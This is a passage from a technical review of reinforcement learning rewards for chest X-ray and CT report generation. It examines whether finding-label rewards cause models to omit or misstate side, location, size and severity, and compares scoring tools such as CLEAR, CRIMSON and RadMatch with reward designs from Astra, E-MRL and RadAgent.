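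In one of the published errors, the model reported only a small right pleural effusion and an opacity in the right lung. A radiologist marked six clinically significant omissions, including a left effusion and an enlarged heart. Both reported findings have a side and one has a size, so a report can keep the details of the findings it includes and still be badly incomplete.

### Labels and RadGraph scores can move in opposite directions

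Two experiments suggest that a drop in RadGraph F1 alongside better label scores isn't a dependable warning that reports are losing details. In both, researchers applied reinforcement learning to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL without radiology SFT and compared it with SFT alone.

Liu and colleagues found slightly better label similarity after reinforcement learning (0.435 compared with 0.426) but a lower RadGraph F1 (0.198 compared with 0.236). By contrast, Gundersen and colleagues, who used RadCliQ as the reward, found a higher RadGraph F1 after reinforcement learning (22.5 compared with 19.0 on their scale) but a much lower macro F1 for labels (22.3 compared with 30.5).

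The rewards were similar, but the training data and reports differed, and such differences can apparently reverse the result. For instance, Liu and colleagues' model generated both the Findings and the Impression, while Gundersen and colleagues' model generated only the Findings.

Like Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues attribute their low RadGraph F1 to the score's sensitivity to phrasing. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after SFT, label similarity rose to 0.478 and RadGraph F1 to 0.267, both higher than with either method alone. A model that has already learned the radiologists' phrasing may be able to improve its findings without losing words that match theirs.

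### Comparing whole sentences

A reward can also compare reports sentence by sentence, without extracting clinical terms. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, treat a report as an unordered set of sentences, since radiologists can list findings in almost any order. A general-purpose language model turns each sentence into a vector. The distance between two sentences is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{cosine similarity})$$

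To compute the Chamfer reward, the program pairs each generated sentence with the nearest reference sentence, and each reference sentence with the nearest generated one. It then averages the distances in each direction and subtracts the mean of the two averages from 1. A missing sentence lowers the reward, which discourages very short reports.

Across three models and two datasets, Gulluk and colleagues found that training on rewards of this kind improved RadGraph F1 by an average of 7.8%, CheXbert F1 by 4.5% and BERTScore by 6.8%, relative to the alternatives. These averages don't measure side, location and severity separately.

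The penalty for a wrong side could be small. In an example with invented similarities, the reference has five sentences, and the generated report copies all of them but changes "right" to "left" in one. If the two versions of that sentence have a similarity of 0.95, the distance is 0.025 and the reward falls by 0.005. If the report omits the sentence instead, and the nearest remaining sentence has a similarity of 0.5, the reward falls by 0.025, five times as much. With these values, the reward favors mentioning the finding but gives little incentive to get its side right.

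Gulluk and colleagues also tested a stricter reward, Hausdorff, which depends only on the worst-matched sentence in either report. A wrong side therefore doesn't affect the reward if any other sentence matches less well.

### Choosing among finished reports

Training can fail for reasons that have little to do with the score, such as a missing KL penalty or a weak starting model. One way to separate the score's effects from these problems is to have a model write several reports and see which one each score ranks highest.

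Guo and colleagues compared BLEU-4 and label F1 scores on four reports for each of 2,130 validation images. Before reinforcement learning, the same report scored highest on both metrics for 62% of images. After training on BLEU-4, this agreement rose to 78%.

Guo and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked. Loss of variety could also explain it. If the four reports become nearly identical, there are fewer differences for the scores to rank differently, and ties may count as agreement if the program always picks the first of the tied reports. The experiment also doesn't show which score would rank the report with the correct side or severity highest.

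Gulluk and colleagues improved reports from models they couldn't train, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by choosing among candidate reports. A new patient has no reference report, so they kept the candidate closest to the reports in the training data. Across these models and their own, this raised BERTScore by an average of 16.4% over choosing at random.

This method can reject implausible or oddly worded reports, but its score doesn't depend on the patient's image. If one candidate puts an effusion on the right and another puts it on the left, the higher score goes to whichever sentence is closer to past reports. The large gain in BERTScore therefore shows how much a text score can improve without any new evidence about side, location or severity.

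### When the score favors longer reports

*CheXalign* (Hein et al., 2024) used automatic scores to build pairs of better and worse reports, then trained generators with DPO to prefer the better ones. Optimizing GREEN this way lengthened the reports, the opposite problem from the short RadGraph reports.

Under GREEN, an extra sentence can raise the score if it matches the reference, and a false one may not lower it if the language model classifies the error as insignificant. A generator can therefore raise its score by adding normal statements that are likely to be true, such as "the bones are intact". A longer report can include more attributes, but the added text may contain none.

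Gundersen and colleagues found that the BERTScore and GLEU rewards led to slightly higher GREEN scores than RadCliQ (33.1 and 33.7 compared with 32.7), but also to reports about 20% longer. They suggest that length may explain part of the difference in scores. Comparing the GREEN scores of reports of similar length would test this, but a separate count of location and severity errors would still be needed to tell whether the longer reports described their findings more accurately.

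## Has anyone measured side, location and severity before and after reinforcement learning?

Apparently nobody has published this comparison for a reward based only on findings. The test would be fairly simple, and researchers already have most of the tools for it.

### What a fair test needs

In this test, researchers score reports from a model that has finished SFT, train the model further on a presence-level reward such as CheXbert F1, and then score its new reports on the same images. The reward should not include BLEU or any other text score, because these also reward attribute words. The prompt and the method of generating text should stay the same.

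Two rates matter for each attribute: how often the report states it and how often it is correct. Both cover only the findings that the model gets right. In the invented example below, the test images show 100 pleural effusions, and the reference reports give a side for each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Effusions found | 60 | 80 |
| Side stated | 54 | 56 |
| Side correct | 50 | 50 |
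| Side wrong | 4 | 6 |
| Side omitted | 6 | 24 |
| Share of found effusions with a side | 90% | 70% |
| Share of found effusions with the correct side | 83% | 63% |

The model now finds 20 more effusions but reports most of them without a side, which lowers the share with a stated side from 90% to 70%. The reports contain exactly as many correct sides as before, so the lower share alone could be mistaken for a loss of information.

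The second rate isn't enough by itself either, because it doesn't distinguish wrong sides from missing ones. A model that found 80 effusions and gave a side for every one, but got 30 wrong, would also have the correct side for 63%. When the model in the table fails to give the correct side, it usually omits the side, and it gives the wrong one only six times.

Even with both rates, readers can't tell what happened to the 60 effusions that the model found before training. Suppose it still finds all of them. It might describe them as before and state a side for only two of the 20 new ones, getting both wrong. Or it might state a side for only 42 of the original 60, with 38 correct, and for 14 of the new ones, with 12 correct. Both cases produce the totals in the table, but only in the second has training removed details from findings that the model already reported. Researchers would therefore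 need to give separate rates for the findings that the model mentions both before and after training.

Two controls would help identify the cause of any change. Repeating the training from the same SFT model would show how much the rates vary by chance. Training another copy on random rewards would show how much of the change comes from reinforcement learning in general, since random rewards can also reduce the variety of a model's wording.

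### How the available tools treat a missing attribute

In *A Chain of Diagnosis Framework for Accurate and Explainable Radiology Report Generation*, Jin, Che and colleagues (2025) trained AttriBert, a text classifier inspired by CheXbert, to extract attributes from reports. It has three classes for side (left, right or both lungs), five for height in the lung (from apex to base) and three for severity (mild, moderate or severe). On 3,858 test samples, its accuracy was 0.951 for side, 0.954 for height and 0.973 for severity.

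None of these classes means "not stated", and Jin and colleagues don't explain how they score a report that omits an attribute. If they exclude such reports, the model in the table would score 93% before training (50 of 54) and 89% after it (50 of 56), and these scores would not reflect the rise in omissions. If they count omissions as errors, the score would fall from 83% to 63%.

They also describe AttriBert as classifying a report, not each finding in it. If so, it can't detect when a generator swaps the sides of an effusion and an atelectasis, because the reference and the generated report each describe findings in both lungs.

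*CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn each report into a table of 13 conditions and their attributes. It scores the attributes only for conditions that the generated report correctly identifies as present, as the test requires. Severity can be "severe", "moderate", "mild", "mixed" or "N/A", and its score is the share of exact matches. If the reference has "moderate", a missing grade and a wrong one both count as misses, but researchers could tell them apart by counting the "N/A" entries.

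The same formula counts two "N/A" entries as a match, so a model can get credit for severity when neither report mentions it. This could matter a lot, because Jin and colleagues found a severity label for only 22.3% of the MIMIC-CXR images with positive findings in their data. A fair test should include only findings that have a severity grade in the reference report.

CLEAR treats side as part of a free-text location, such as "left mid lung atelectasis", and measures how similar the phrases are. With ROUGE-L, similarity depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. In an illustrative calculation against that phrase, "right mid lung atelectasis" scores 0.75 and "lung atelectasis" scores 0.67. The phrase with the wrong side scores higher than the one with no side, as can also happen under RadGraph F1.

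CLEAR can also ask a language model, o1-mini, to judge the similarity. Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.994 between these judgments and radiologists' ratings. However, we get exactly the same correlation from just the four averages they publish, one for each combination of two attributes and two extraction models, so it is little evidence of agreement on individual reports. Extraction also introduces errors. GPT-4o's severity entries exactly matched the radiologist-corrected entries only 67% of the time, and such mistakes could hide a modest change in a generator.

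CRIMSON, from Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, gives each abnormal finding a weight $w$ for its clinical importance. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that changes care but isn't urgent, 0.25 for one that needs no action and 0 for an expected or harmless one. A finding that appears in both reports earns the credit

$$w \cdot \frac{w}{w + E}$$

where $E$ increases by 0.5 for each significant attribute error. Naming the wrong lung is a significant error, and so is writing "small" for "large", but the difference between "small" and "tiny" is negligible. A moderate effusion has a weight of 0.5, so naming the wrong side halves its credit. Baharoon and colleagues give no explicit rule for an omitted side, which leaves the language model that does the scoring to decide whether it is significant.

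*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit rules. It uses a language model to split both reports into individual findings and pair those that describe the same thing. It then compares each pair on ten attributes, using fixed rules and the language model. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care and minor if the generated report is partly right.

If the reference gives "left" or "right" for an abnormal finding and the generated report gives no side, RadMatch generally counts a major error, just as it does for the wrong side. A missing size is a major error only if doctors track or stage the lesion by size and the report doesn't give even a rough size, such as "subcentimeter". If the generated report adds a side that the reference lacks, RadMatch counts no error. This avoids penalizing correct additions, but it also leaves incorrect ones uncounted.

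RadMatch's scores therefore combine omitted and wrong sides. But RadMatch records the side of each finding in both reports as left, right, bilateral or none, so researchers could calculate both rates the test needs. That makes it the most suitable of these tools for side. For location and severity, researchers would have to check the text of the paired findings to separate omissions from errors.

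Radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 examinations, 12 of them chest X-rays. They confirmed 98.5% of its pairings but changed 12 of the 44 attribute grades that it had marked as minor or major. Several language models agreed with radiologists about equally well on ReXVal, but their average error counts ranged from 1.40 to 1.62 per report. Researchers would therefore have to score reports with the same language model before and after training, or the switch could look like an effect of the reward.

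### One set of reports, three different verdicts

The next table applies the rules of three tools to the invented effusions above. It assumes that each effusion is moderate and the only abnormality in its report, and that the model adds no false findings.

| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR's exact-match rule, applied to side | 83% | 63% |
| RadMatch, accuracy for side | 83% | 63% |
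| RadMatch, recall of significant findings | 50% | 50% |
| CRIMSON, if an omitted side is significant | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CRIMSON, if an omitted side is negligible | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The same reports look worse, unchanged or better depending on the score. RadMatch's recall stays at 50% because it counts only findings without a major error, and the number of effusions with the correct side hasn't changed. CRIMSON rises in either case because each newly found effusion earns at least half credit.

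Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit because an imprecise finding can still direct a radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This is a good reason to use CRIMSON to judge how useful a report is. But with partial credit, a higher CRIMSON score after reinforcement learning wouldn't show that the model had kept the details of its findings.

Overall scores correlated weakly with the number of location and severity errors in an experiment on CT reports. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 100 reports in three versions, with planted errors in most of the versions, and radiologists logged every error they found. The rank correlation between a report's CRIMSON score and its number of location errors was 0.12, and for RadMatch's total error count it was 0.03. Two radiologists' counts of location errors correlated with each other at 0.66. For severity errors, the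 correlations were 0.09 for CRIMSON, 0.01 for RadMatch and 0.58 between the radiologists.

Location and severity errors each made up no more than 6% of the errors the radiologists logged, so a total count can easily miss a change in them. RadMatch's separate counts for each attribute may do better, but Corbière and colleagues did not test them in this way.

### The closest published results

The papers that introduce AttriBert, CLEAR, CRIMSON and RadMatch don't compare the same generator before and after reinforcement learning. The training papers in the previous two sections, including those on DEER, CLARIFID, RadVLM, EditGRPO and UniRG-CXR, don't measure side, location and severity separately. None of these sources gives attribute scores for ESC-RL, another report generator. Astra's comparison of rewards, described in the next section, addresses a related question.

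CARE-X comes close to providing this comparison. Its developers scored the model with CRIMSON after reinforcement learning, but not the fine-tuned model from which that training started. An overall CRIMSON score would also combine side, location and severity with the findings.

The paper on Random DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences between reports, includes examples of reports that became more detailed after training. These examples show that further training doesn't have to make reports vaguer, but they don't show how often it added or lost details, or how often the added details were correct.

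### A CT model that leaves out sizes

Corbière and colleagues report attribute results for the public version of NV-Reason-CT, a CT model that Myronenko and colleagues trained with GRPO on a list of findings without attributes. The public version presumably includes this training.

On Merlin-CT, a collection of abdominal CT scans, the reference reports gave 1,852 sizes for the findings that NV-Reason-CT matched, and NV-Reason-CT gave 13 of them. Another model, nnFoundationViT, which combines a fixed image encoder with a language model fine-tuned on reports, gave most of the sizes but got only 58% of them right.

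Training with a reward that doesn't score size may explain why NV-Reason-CT's reports leave size out, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

- The public version of NV-Reason-CT did not train on Merlin-CT, whereas nnFoundationViT did, so the two models had different opportunities to learn how these reports describe size. This can't be the whole explanation, because NV-Reason-CT also rarely stated sizes on CT-RATE, a collection that it did train on.
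- The model may have omitted sizes before GRPO. The attribute questions that Myronenko and colleagues describe in its SFT data cover location, side and severity, which may have taught it little about reporting measurements.

The most common minor attribute error was an imprecise location, with 1,063 cases across 1,549 CT-RATE examinations. Many of these would count as vague attributes as this report uses the term. To find out whether GRPO made locations vaguer or sizes rarer, someone would have to run RadMatch on the model after SFT but before GRPO.

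### Attributes can be poor without reinforcement learning

Generators can find more abnormalities without describing them any better, even when they are not trained by reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues used AttriBert to score many generators on MIMIC-CXR, and they describe none of them as trained by reinforcement learning. The table compares three of them. PromptMRG gives its text generator a disease classifier's results. Chain of Diagnosis, Jin and colleagues' own system, first answers questions about which findings are present, where they are and how severe they are, then writes the report from the answers.

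| System | CheXbert F1 | Side | Height | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.362 | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.719 |
| PromptMRG | 0.476 | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.714 |
| Chain of Diagnosis | 0.479 | 0.514 | 0.495 | 0.749 |

PromptMRG's CheXbert F1 is 11 points higher than the baseline's, but its scores for side, location and severity are all slightly lower. Chain of Diagnosis has almost the same CheXbert F1 as PromptMRG but scores 8 points higher on side. A good score for finding labels is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the three attributes.

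This resembles what critics of label rewards fear, but these systems learned from reference texts, and the extra information PromptMRG received was about diagnoses. The result suggests that attributes improve when a system receives information about them, whatever the training method. The comparison isn't controlled, because the systems differ in several ways and it is unclear how omitted attributes were treated.

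AttriBert's severity score also seems to separate good generators from bad ones only weakly. LLaVA-Med, a general medical model with a CheXbert F1 of 0.154, still scored 0.657 for severity. This may be because one severity class is very common in the reference reports, so a model can often match it by default.

Missing details may also result from incomplete training data. In one published example, Chain of Diagnosis omitted the severity of a pleural effusion from its intermediate answers. Jin and colleagues say such gaps arise because training examples don't always include every attribute.

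*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a wider range of models. It turned 6,857 reference reports into about 660,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model then tried to answer using only the generated reports. Ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated these reports for chest X-rays and for CT scans of the brain, chest and abdomen.

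The models were most accurate on questions about whether a finding was present. Accuracy for location and size was moderate and varied more between models and datasets, while accuracy for attributes such as the margin of a lesion was often close to zero. Developers probably didn't train GPT-5.4 or Gemini on CheXbert F1, so low accuracy on these details alone is not evidence of damage from a finding-label reward. Location and size may be harder to read from an image, or the models may not have learned how much detail a radiologist would include.

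Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In ReportQA's overall score, if the answer about a finding's presence is wrong, every other answer about that finding is counted as wrong too. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they compared attributes under the same rule. If they did, the invented model that found 60 of 100 effusions and gave 50 correct sides would score 60% for presence and 50% for side, even though it gave the correct side for 83% of the effusions it found.

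Researchers could also use ReportQA for the before-and-after test. Its answer choices include "Insufficient information", which is the right choice when a report omits the side. The score counts both this answer and a wrong side as errors, but researchers could count them separately.

### Does the model fail to see the side, or fail to write it?

If a model's reports mention side less often after reinforcement learning, the model may have become worse at recognizing side, or it may still recognize it but leave it out. Shi and colleagues' tests could help distinguish between these, because they asked models direct questions about the images as well as having them write reports. On brain CT scans, Qwen3.5 models of several sizes did better on direct questions than when writing reports, which suggests that reports leave out some of what a model can recognize.

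They also compared a small Qwen model after SFT on reports with the original model. The fine-tuned model wrote reports, while the original answered direct questions. The fine-tuned model did better on broad categories of findings but only about as well on specific ones. SFT may therefore teach a model how reports usually read without teaching it much about fine detail. If so, later reinforcement learning would have less detail to remove.

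Researchers could ask a generator the same direct questions about the side of each finding before and after training with finding-label rewards. If its answers stayed equally accurate but its reports stated side less often, the reward would have changed what the model writes more than what it recognizes. The missing sides might then be fairly easy to restore, for example with a prompt that asks for them.

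The wording of a direct question can reveal part of the answer. A question about the side of an effusion implies that there is one, and a model that guesses between left and right will often be correct. Shi and colleagues found that models could get a fair number of answers right without seeing any image. GPT-4o-mini scored higher without images than with them, both when it wrote reports and when it answered questions. Testing both versions of the generator without images would show how many of their correct sides come from guessing.

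## Have rewards that score attributes in the text been tried?

Several teams published such rewards in 2026, mostly for CT scans. The most useful evidence comes from two systems, Astra and E-MRL. In both, a reward that scored attributes improved both the attributes and the detection of findings. Both teams also trained a copy of their model on findings alone and scored its attributes before and after, which is close to the test in the previous section. The attribute scores mostly fell a little, but they don't separate missing attributes from wrong ones.

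### Keywords for degree and location

In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. After SFT, they used GRPO with a reward adapted from FORTE, a score that compares the keywords of two reports in four categories.

- Degree covers size, intensity, severity and quantity, with words such as "mild", "diffuse", "multiple" and "enlarged".
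- Landmark covers organs and positions, such as "liver" or "right kidney".
- Feature covers the visible abnormality, such as "thickening", "lesion" or "stone".
- Impression covers diagnoses, such as "pancreatitis".

The reward is the average of the four scores in each anatomical region, averaged again over the $G$ regions:

$$r = \frac{1}{4G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(D_g + L_g + F_g + I_g\right)$$

The letters stand for the Degree, Landmark, Feature and Impression scores in region $g$, so Degree and Landmark make up half of the reward. A report that repeats itself gets a reward of zero.

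The attribute labels come from the radiologists' own words. A language model, DeepSeek, collected candidate keywords from 90,678 reports, and two clinicians helped remove irrelevant terms and group synonyms. DeepSeek also rewrote each report to follow a fixed order of ten chest or thirteen abdominal regions and deleted statements about normal anatomy. Comparing keywords within a region prevents the program from matching a liver cyst with a kidney cyst, which could happen when the original FORTE paired similar sentences.

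The regions are large, however, and both lungs count as one. If the radiologist describes a small nodule in the right lung and a large mass in the left, and the model swaps the two sizes, the region's keywords stay the same, so the reward should not change. The entity-only RadGraph reward has the same weakness.

A missing keyword and a wrong one both fail to match the reference, but if each category score is an F1, the wrong one lowers the score more. For example, if the reference has "small" and "multiple", a report with only "multiple" would score 0.67 for Degree, and one with "large" and "multiple" would score 0.50.

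### What a label reward did to the keywords

Wang and colleagues trained the same SFT model with several rewards and tested the results on 1,564 chest scans from CT-RATE. For the label reward, RadBERT, a text classifier similar in purpose to CheXbert, checked the generated and reference reports for 18 abnormalities, and the reward was the F1 between the two sets of labels. The text-overlap reward averaged BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

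| Reward | Label F1 | Degree | Landmark | Feature | Impression | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 0.510 | 0.390 | 0.496 | 0.340 | 0.383 | 0.406 |
| RadBERT labels | 0.547 | 0.367 | 0.481 | 0.358 | 0.401 | 0.456 |
| Text overlap | 0.531 | 0.425 | 0.543 | 0.404 | 0.424 | 0.499 |
| RaTEScore | 0.538 | 0.399 | 0.546 | 0.406 | 0.421 | 0.331 |
| Original FORTE | 0.499 | 0.423 | 0.523 | 0.368 | 0.417 | 0.404 |
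| Updated FORTE | 0.548 | 0.455 | 0.560 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.492 |

The label reward improved the scores for labels, features and diagnoses but lowered those for degree and location, as critics of label rewards would expect. The 95% confidence intervals before and after training don't overlap for Degree, but they do for Landmark. These intervals account for the choice of test scans but not for random variation between training runs.

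The label reward raised recall from 0.464 to 0.538, so the Degree and Landmark scores may have fallen because the model described only the added findings badly. But the text-overlap reward also raised recall, to 0.513, and its Degree and Landmark scores went up. Extra findings alone therefore don't seem enough to lower these scores. Keyword counts can't confirm the cause, because they don't show which finding each word describes.

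BLEU-1 rose under the label reward while Degree fell. A developer who monitored only word overlap and finding labels would have seen both improve and missed the fall in Degree.

Training with the updated FORTE reward produced the same label F1 as training with the label reward, even though FORTE doesn't score those labels directly. There was therefore no sign that rewarding details made the model worse at finding abnormalities. FORTE also led to much higher scores for degree and location. Some advantage on the four keyword scores is unsurprising, since they were the training target, but RaTEScore, which was not a target, also rose from 0.389 to 0.412 with FORTE. With the label reward it was almost unchanged, at 0.387.

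Text overlap produced about half of FORTE's gain in Degree and three-quarters of its gain in Landmark, probably in part because the rewritten references contain almost no statements about normal findings, so a larger share of their words describe abnormalities. Overlap might improve these attributes less on ordinary chest X-ray reports, where stock sentences about normal anatomy are common.

The choice of keywords also mattered. Label F1 fell slightly after reinforcement learning with the original FORTE. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original list's limited vocabulary, although the original method of pairing sentences may have contributed.

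The final Astra model still left out or misstated details. In one published case, the radiologist described marked thickening of the right side wall of the bladder, where there was a tumour. Astra wrote "marked circumferential wall thickening", which has the correct severity but the wrong location. In another case, a reviewing radiologist marked Astra's report down for not describing a gallstone in detail.

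### Scoring each attribute of a tumour

E-MRL has a narrower task. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *E-MRL*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write reports on tumours of the liver, pancreas and kidney, one organ at a time. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,r_e + 0.5\,r_f + 0.2\,r_c$$

where $r_e$ is 1 if the report is right about whether there is a tumour and 0 otherwise. The attribute term is

$$r_f = 0.3\,s_{\text{size}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{location}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{enhancement}}$$

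where enhancement means how the tumour takes up contrast dye. A language model with 235 billion parameters, Qwen-235B, judges each attribute as a match (1) or not (0). The last term, $r_c$, checks the attributes again on a single slice that the model has chosen as evidence.

A report that puts the tumour in the wrong place loses 0.2 of the total reward, because location makes up 0.4 of $r_f$, which makes up half of the total. A report that gives no location also loses 0.2, because the reward has no separate rule for omissions.

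The reference reports come from RadGPT, which uses segmentation models to outline tumours on the scan. This is a practical way to deal with radiologists leaving details out, because a program can describe every tumour in the same form. However, RadGPT's mistakes are then treated as correct. Li and colleagues had experienced radiologists review the data, which should have removed some of these mistakes.

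The ablation added the terms one at a time. Detection is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and all columns are averages over the three organs.

| Training | Detection | Size | Location | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 83.6 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 64.7 |
| Existence reward | 85.6 | 59.2 | 47.6 | 63.2 |
| Existence and attribute rewards | 87.0 | 66.1 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| All three terms | 87.9 | 68.6 | 64.2 | 73.7 |

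The existence reward improved detection by two points, but scores for all three attributes fell slightly. Adding the attribute reward improved all four scores. As with Astra, there is no sign of a trade-off between finding the abnormality and describing it.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 102 pancreatic, 207 kidney and 129 liver tumours, with every tumour counted in the attribute scores. If so, a missed tumour counts as an error on each attribute, and the scores can be used to estimate how often the model gave the correct location for the tumours it found. This estimate assumes that the model never gave the correct location for a tumour it missed.

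| Organ | Training | Tumours found | Location correct | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | SFT only | 71 | 55 | 77% |
| Pancreas | Existence reward | 74 | 47 | 64% |
| Pancreas | Existence and attribute rewards | 83 | 66 | 80% |
| Kidney | SFT only | 182 | 152 | 84% |
| Kidney | Existence reward | 179 | 146 | 82% |
| Kidney | Existence and attribute rewards | 182 | 155 | 85% |
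| Liver | SFT only | 112 | 33 | 29% |
| Liver | Existence reward | 112 | 34 | 30% |
| Liver | Existence and attribute rewards | 117 | 60 | 51% |

With the existence reward, the model found more pancreatic tumours but correctly located eight fewer. This is consistent with a loss of detail, but a difference of eight tumours in a single training run could be chance, and the share located correctly barely changed for the other two organs. The attribute reward helped most clearly in the liver, where the model had usually given the wrong location or none. In the pancreas, most of its gain over SFT came from finding more tumours.

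Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to radiology reports in general. Qwen-235B provided the attribute reward and also scored the test reports, so some of the improvement may reflect wording that this judge accepts. Reinforcement learning used about 2,000 scans on which the SFT model had made a mistake about an attribute or the key slice. The model may already have been right about the tumour's existence on many of these scans, which would leave little for the existence reward to improve. SFT had also left the language model itself unchanged, as in DEER.

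### How sure should a model be before it states a side?

E-MRL scores a wrong location zero, the same as a missing one, so guessing a location can raise the reward but never lower it. Some of its improvement could come from guesses in reports where the SFT model gave no location. A developer who wants to discourage guessing has to score errors lower than omissions.

Suppose a reward pays 1 for the correct side, 0 for no side and $-c$ for the wrong side. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, stating a side earns on average

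$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is better than silence only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong side, $c$ | Confidence above which stating a side pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

When a finding is on either the left or the right, the more likely side always has a probability of at least 50%, so a penalty of 1 or less gives the model no reason to leave the side out. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should leave the side out, and one that is 80% sure should state it. A smaller penalty is enough for severity. If three grades are equally likely, a guess is right a third of the time, and any penalty above 0.5 makes it better to leave the grade out.

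Choosing $c$ requires a clinical judgment about how much worse a wrong side is than a missing one. A high value produces reports with few wrong sides but many missing ones, which a radiologist might prefer in a draft that someone will check against the image.

References that omit attributes complicate the choice. Jin and colleagues found a severity label for only 22.3% of images. If references graded the same share of findings, and the program counted every grade missing from the reference as an error, even a model that always graded correctly would match the reference only 22.3% of the time. At any penalty above 0.29, the model would earn more reward by omitting grades, so a reward meant to prevent false grades would teach it never to give one.

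The program could instead ignore an attribute that the reference lacks, but then it would penalize neither correct additions nor invented ones. A generator might learn which findings radiologists rarely measure and invent sizes for them without penalty.

The judge's mistakes have a larger effect when penalties are high. Suppose the judge is a language model that rejects one in ten correct sides and accepts one in ten wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the confidence a report generator needs before it gains by stating a side stays at 50%. With a penalty of 3, it rises from 75% to 81%. With a penalty of 9, even a generator that is certain of the side gains nothing by stating it, because the judge will reject one correct answer in ten.

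### Half credit for the wrong place

Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026), in *RadAgent*, use partial credit. Their system is a language model that starts from a draft chest CT report and calls specialized programs to check it, such as a classifier and a tool that outlines organs. GRPO rewards the quality of the final report and the way the model uses its tools. The quality part is

$$R_{\text{quality}} = F1_{18} + F1_{\text{abnorm}}$$

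The first term compares 18 finding labels. For the second, a language model lists the abnormal findings in both reports and marks each as fully matched, partially matched or missed, then reviews its own decisions. A partial match, such as the correct finding in the wrong location, counts as 0.5:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M_C + 0.5\,P_C}{C}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M_G + 0.5\,P_G}{G}$$

Here $C$ is the number of abnormal findings in the generated report, $G$ is the number in the reference report, $M$ is the number of full matches, and $P$ is the number of partial matches.

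If the only abnormality is a right effusion, the correct report earns 2.0. A report of a left effusion earns 1.5, and a report that misses the effusion earns 0. The penalty is smaller when the report lists more findings. One wrong location among five otherwise correct findings lowers the quality reward only from 2.0 to 1.9.

The judge's instructions define a partial match as the same finding in a different location, which doesn't clearly cover a report that says "effusion" without a side. If the judge gives that report full credit, the model could learn to leave sides out, because stating one adds only the risk of a lower reward. If the judge gives it half credit, the same as a report with the wrong side, the model could learn to guess, because naming a side can raise the reward but not lower it. The definition doesn't include severity, so a small effusion described as large may earn full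 credit.

RadAgent scored 5.8 points higher in macro F1 than the model that wrote its drafts, but Roschewitz and colleagues measured report quality only with the 18 finding labels. They also compared versions of RadAgent with different rewards for tool use. Neither comparison shows whether the half credit made locations more accurate.

They considered GREEN as a measure but rejected it because it favored long lists of normal findings. In their example, the patient has pleural effusions and kidney stones. A report that copies the normal statements, denies the effusions and omits the stones scores 0.88 on GREEN, while a short report that correctly describes the effusions scores 0.22. This is a good reason to limit an attribute reward to abnormal findings, as they did.

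### A reward that scores location but not size

Lin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis*, extract much more than they reward. Their program, CABS, turns each abnormality in a report into a record with its organ, name, location, attributes such as size and density, degree of certainty, and the text that supports it. For each abnormality in the reference, the reward is

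$$r_i = \text{hit}_i \left( l_i d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|l_i - d_i| \right)$$

where $\text{hit}_i$ is 1 if the generated report identifies something relevant, $l_i$ is 1 if the location is correct and $d_i$ is 1 if the abnormality is. A match on both earns 1, and a match on only one earns 0.5. Size and density don't appear in the formula, so only location enters the reward. An omitted location presumably makes $l_i$ zero, the same as a wrong one.

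The full reward adds terms for missed and false findings:

$$R = \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i\Big)^2 + \gamma\Big(1 - \Big(\frac{FP}{M+\varepsilon}\Big)^2\Big) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i + 0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}[M>0]$$

$K$ is the number of abnormalities in the reference, $M$ is the number in the generated report, and $FP$ is the number of false positives. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ balance misses against false alarms, $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the last term is a small bonus for reporting any abnormality.

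The first sum uses running averages, so mistakes about abnormalities early in the list count several times. If the reference has two abnormalities, $\alpha$ is 1 and one location is wrong, the reward falls by 0.41 when the error concerns the first abnormality and by 0.28 when it concerns the second. Lin and colleagues want to penalize early and persistent misses, but an error on the first abnormality isn't necessarily the most harmful unless the list starts with the most important one.

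They compared this reward with several others on CT-RATE, starting each training run from the same 4-billion-parameter SFT model. Recall and F1 measure how well the reports identify abnormalities, and attribute accuracy measures how well they describe details such as size and density.

| Reward | Recall | F1 | Location accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 12.9 | 18.7 | 68.0 | 52.2 |
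| ROUGE | 24.8 | 29.7 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| RadGraph | 19.7 | 25.3 | 57.3 | 55.2 |
| BioBERT similarity | 23.2 | 28.7 | 68.4 | 57.9 |
| Language-model judge | 28.6 | 32.7 | 68.9 | 59.0 |
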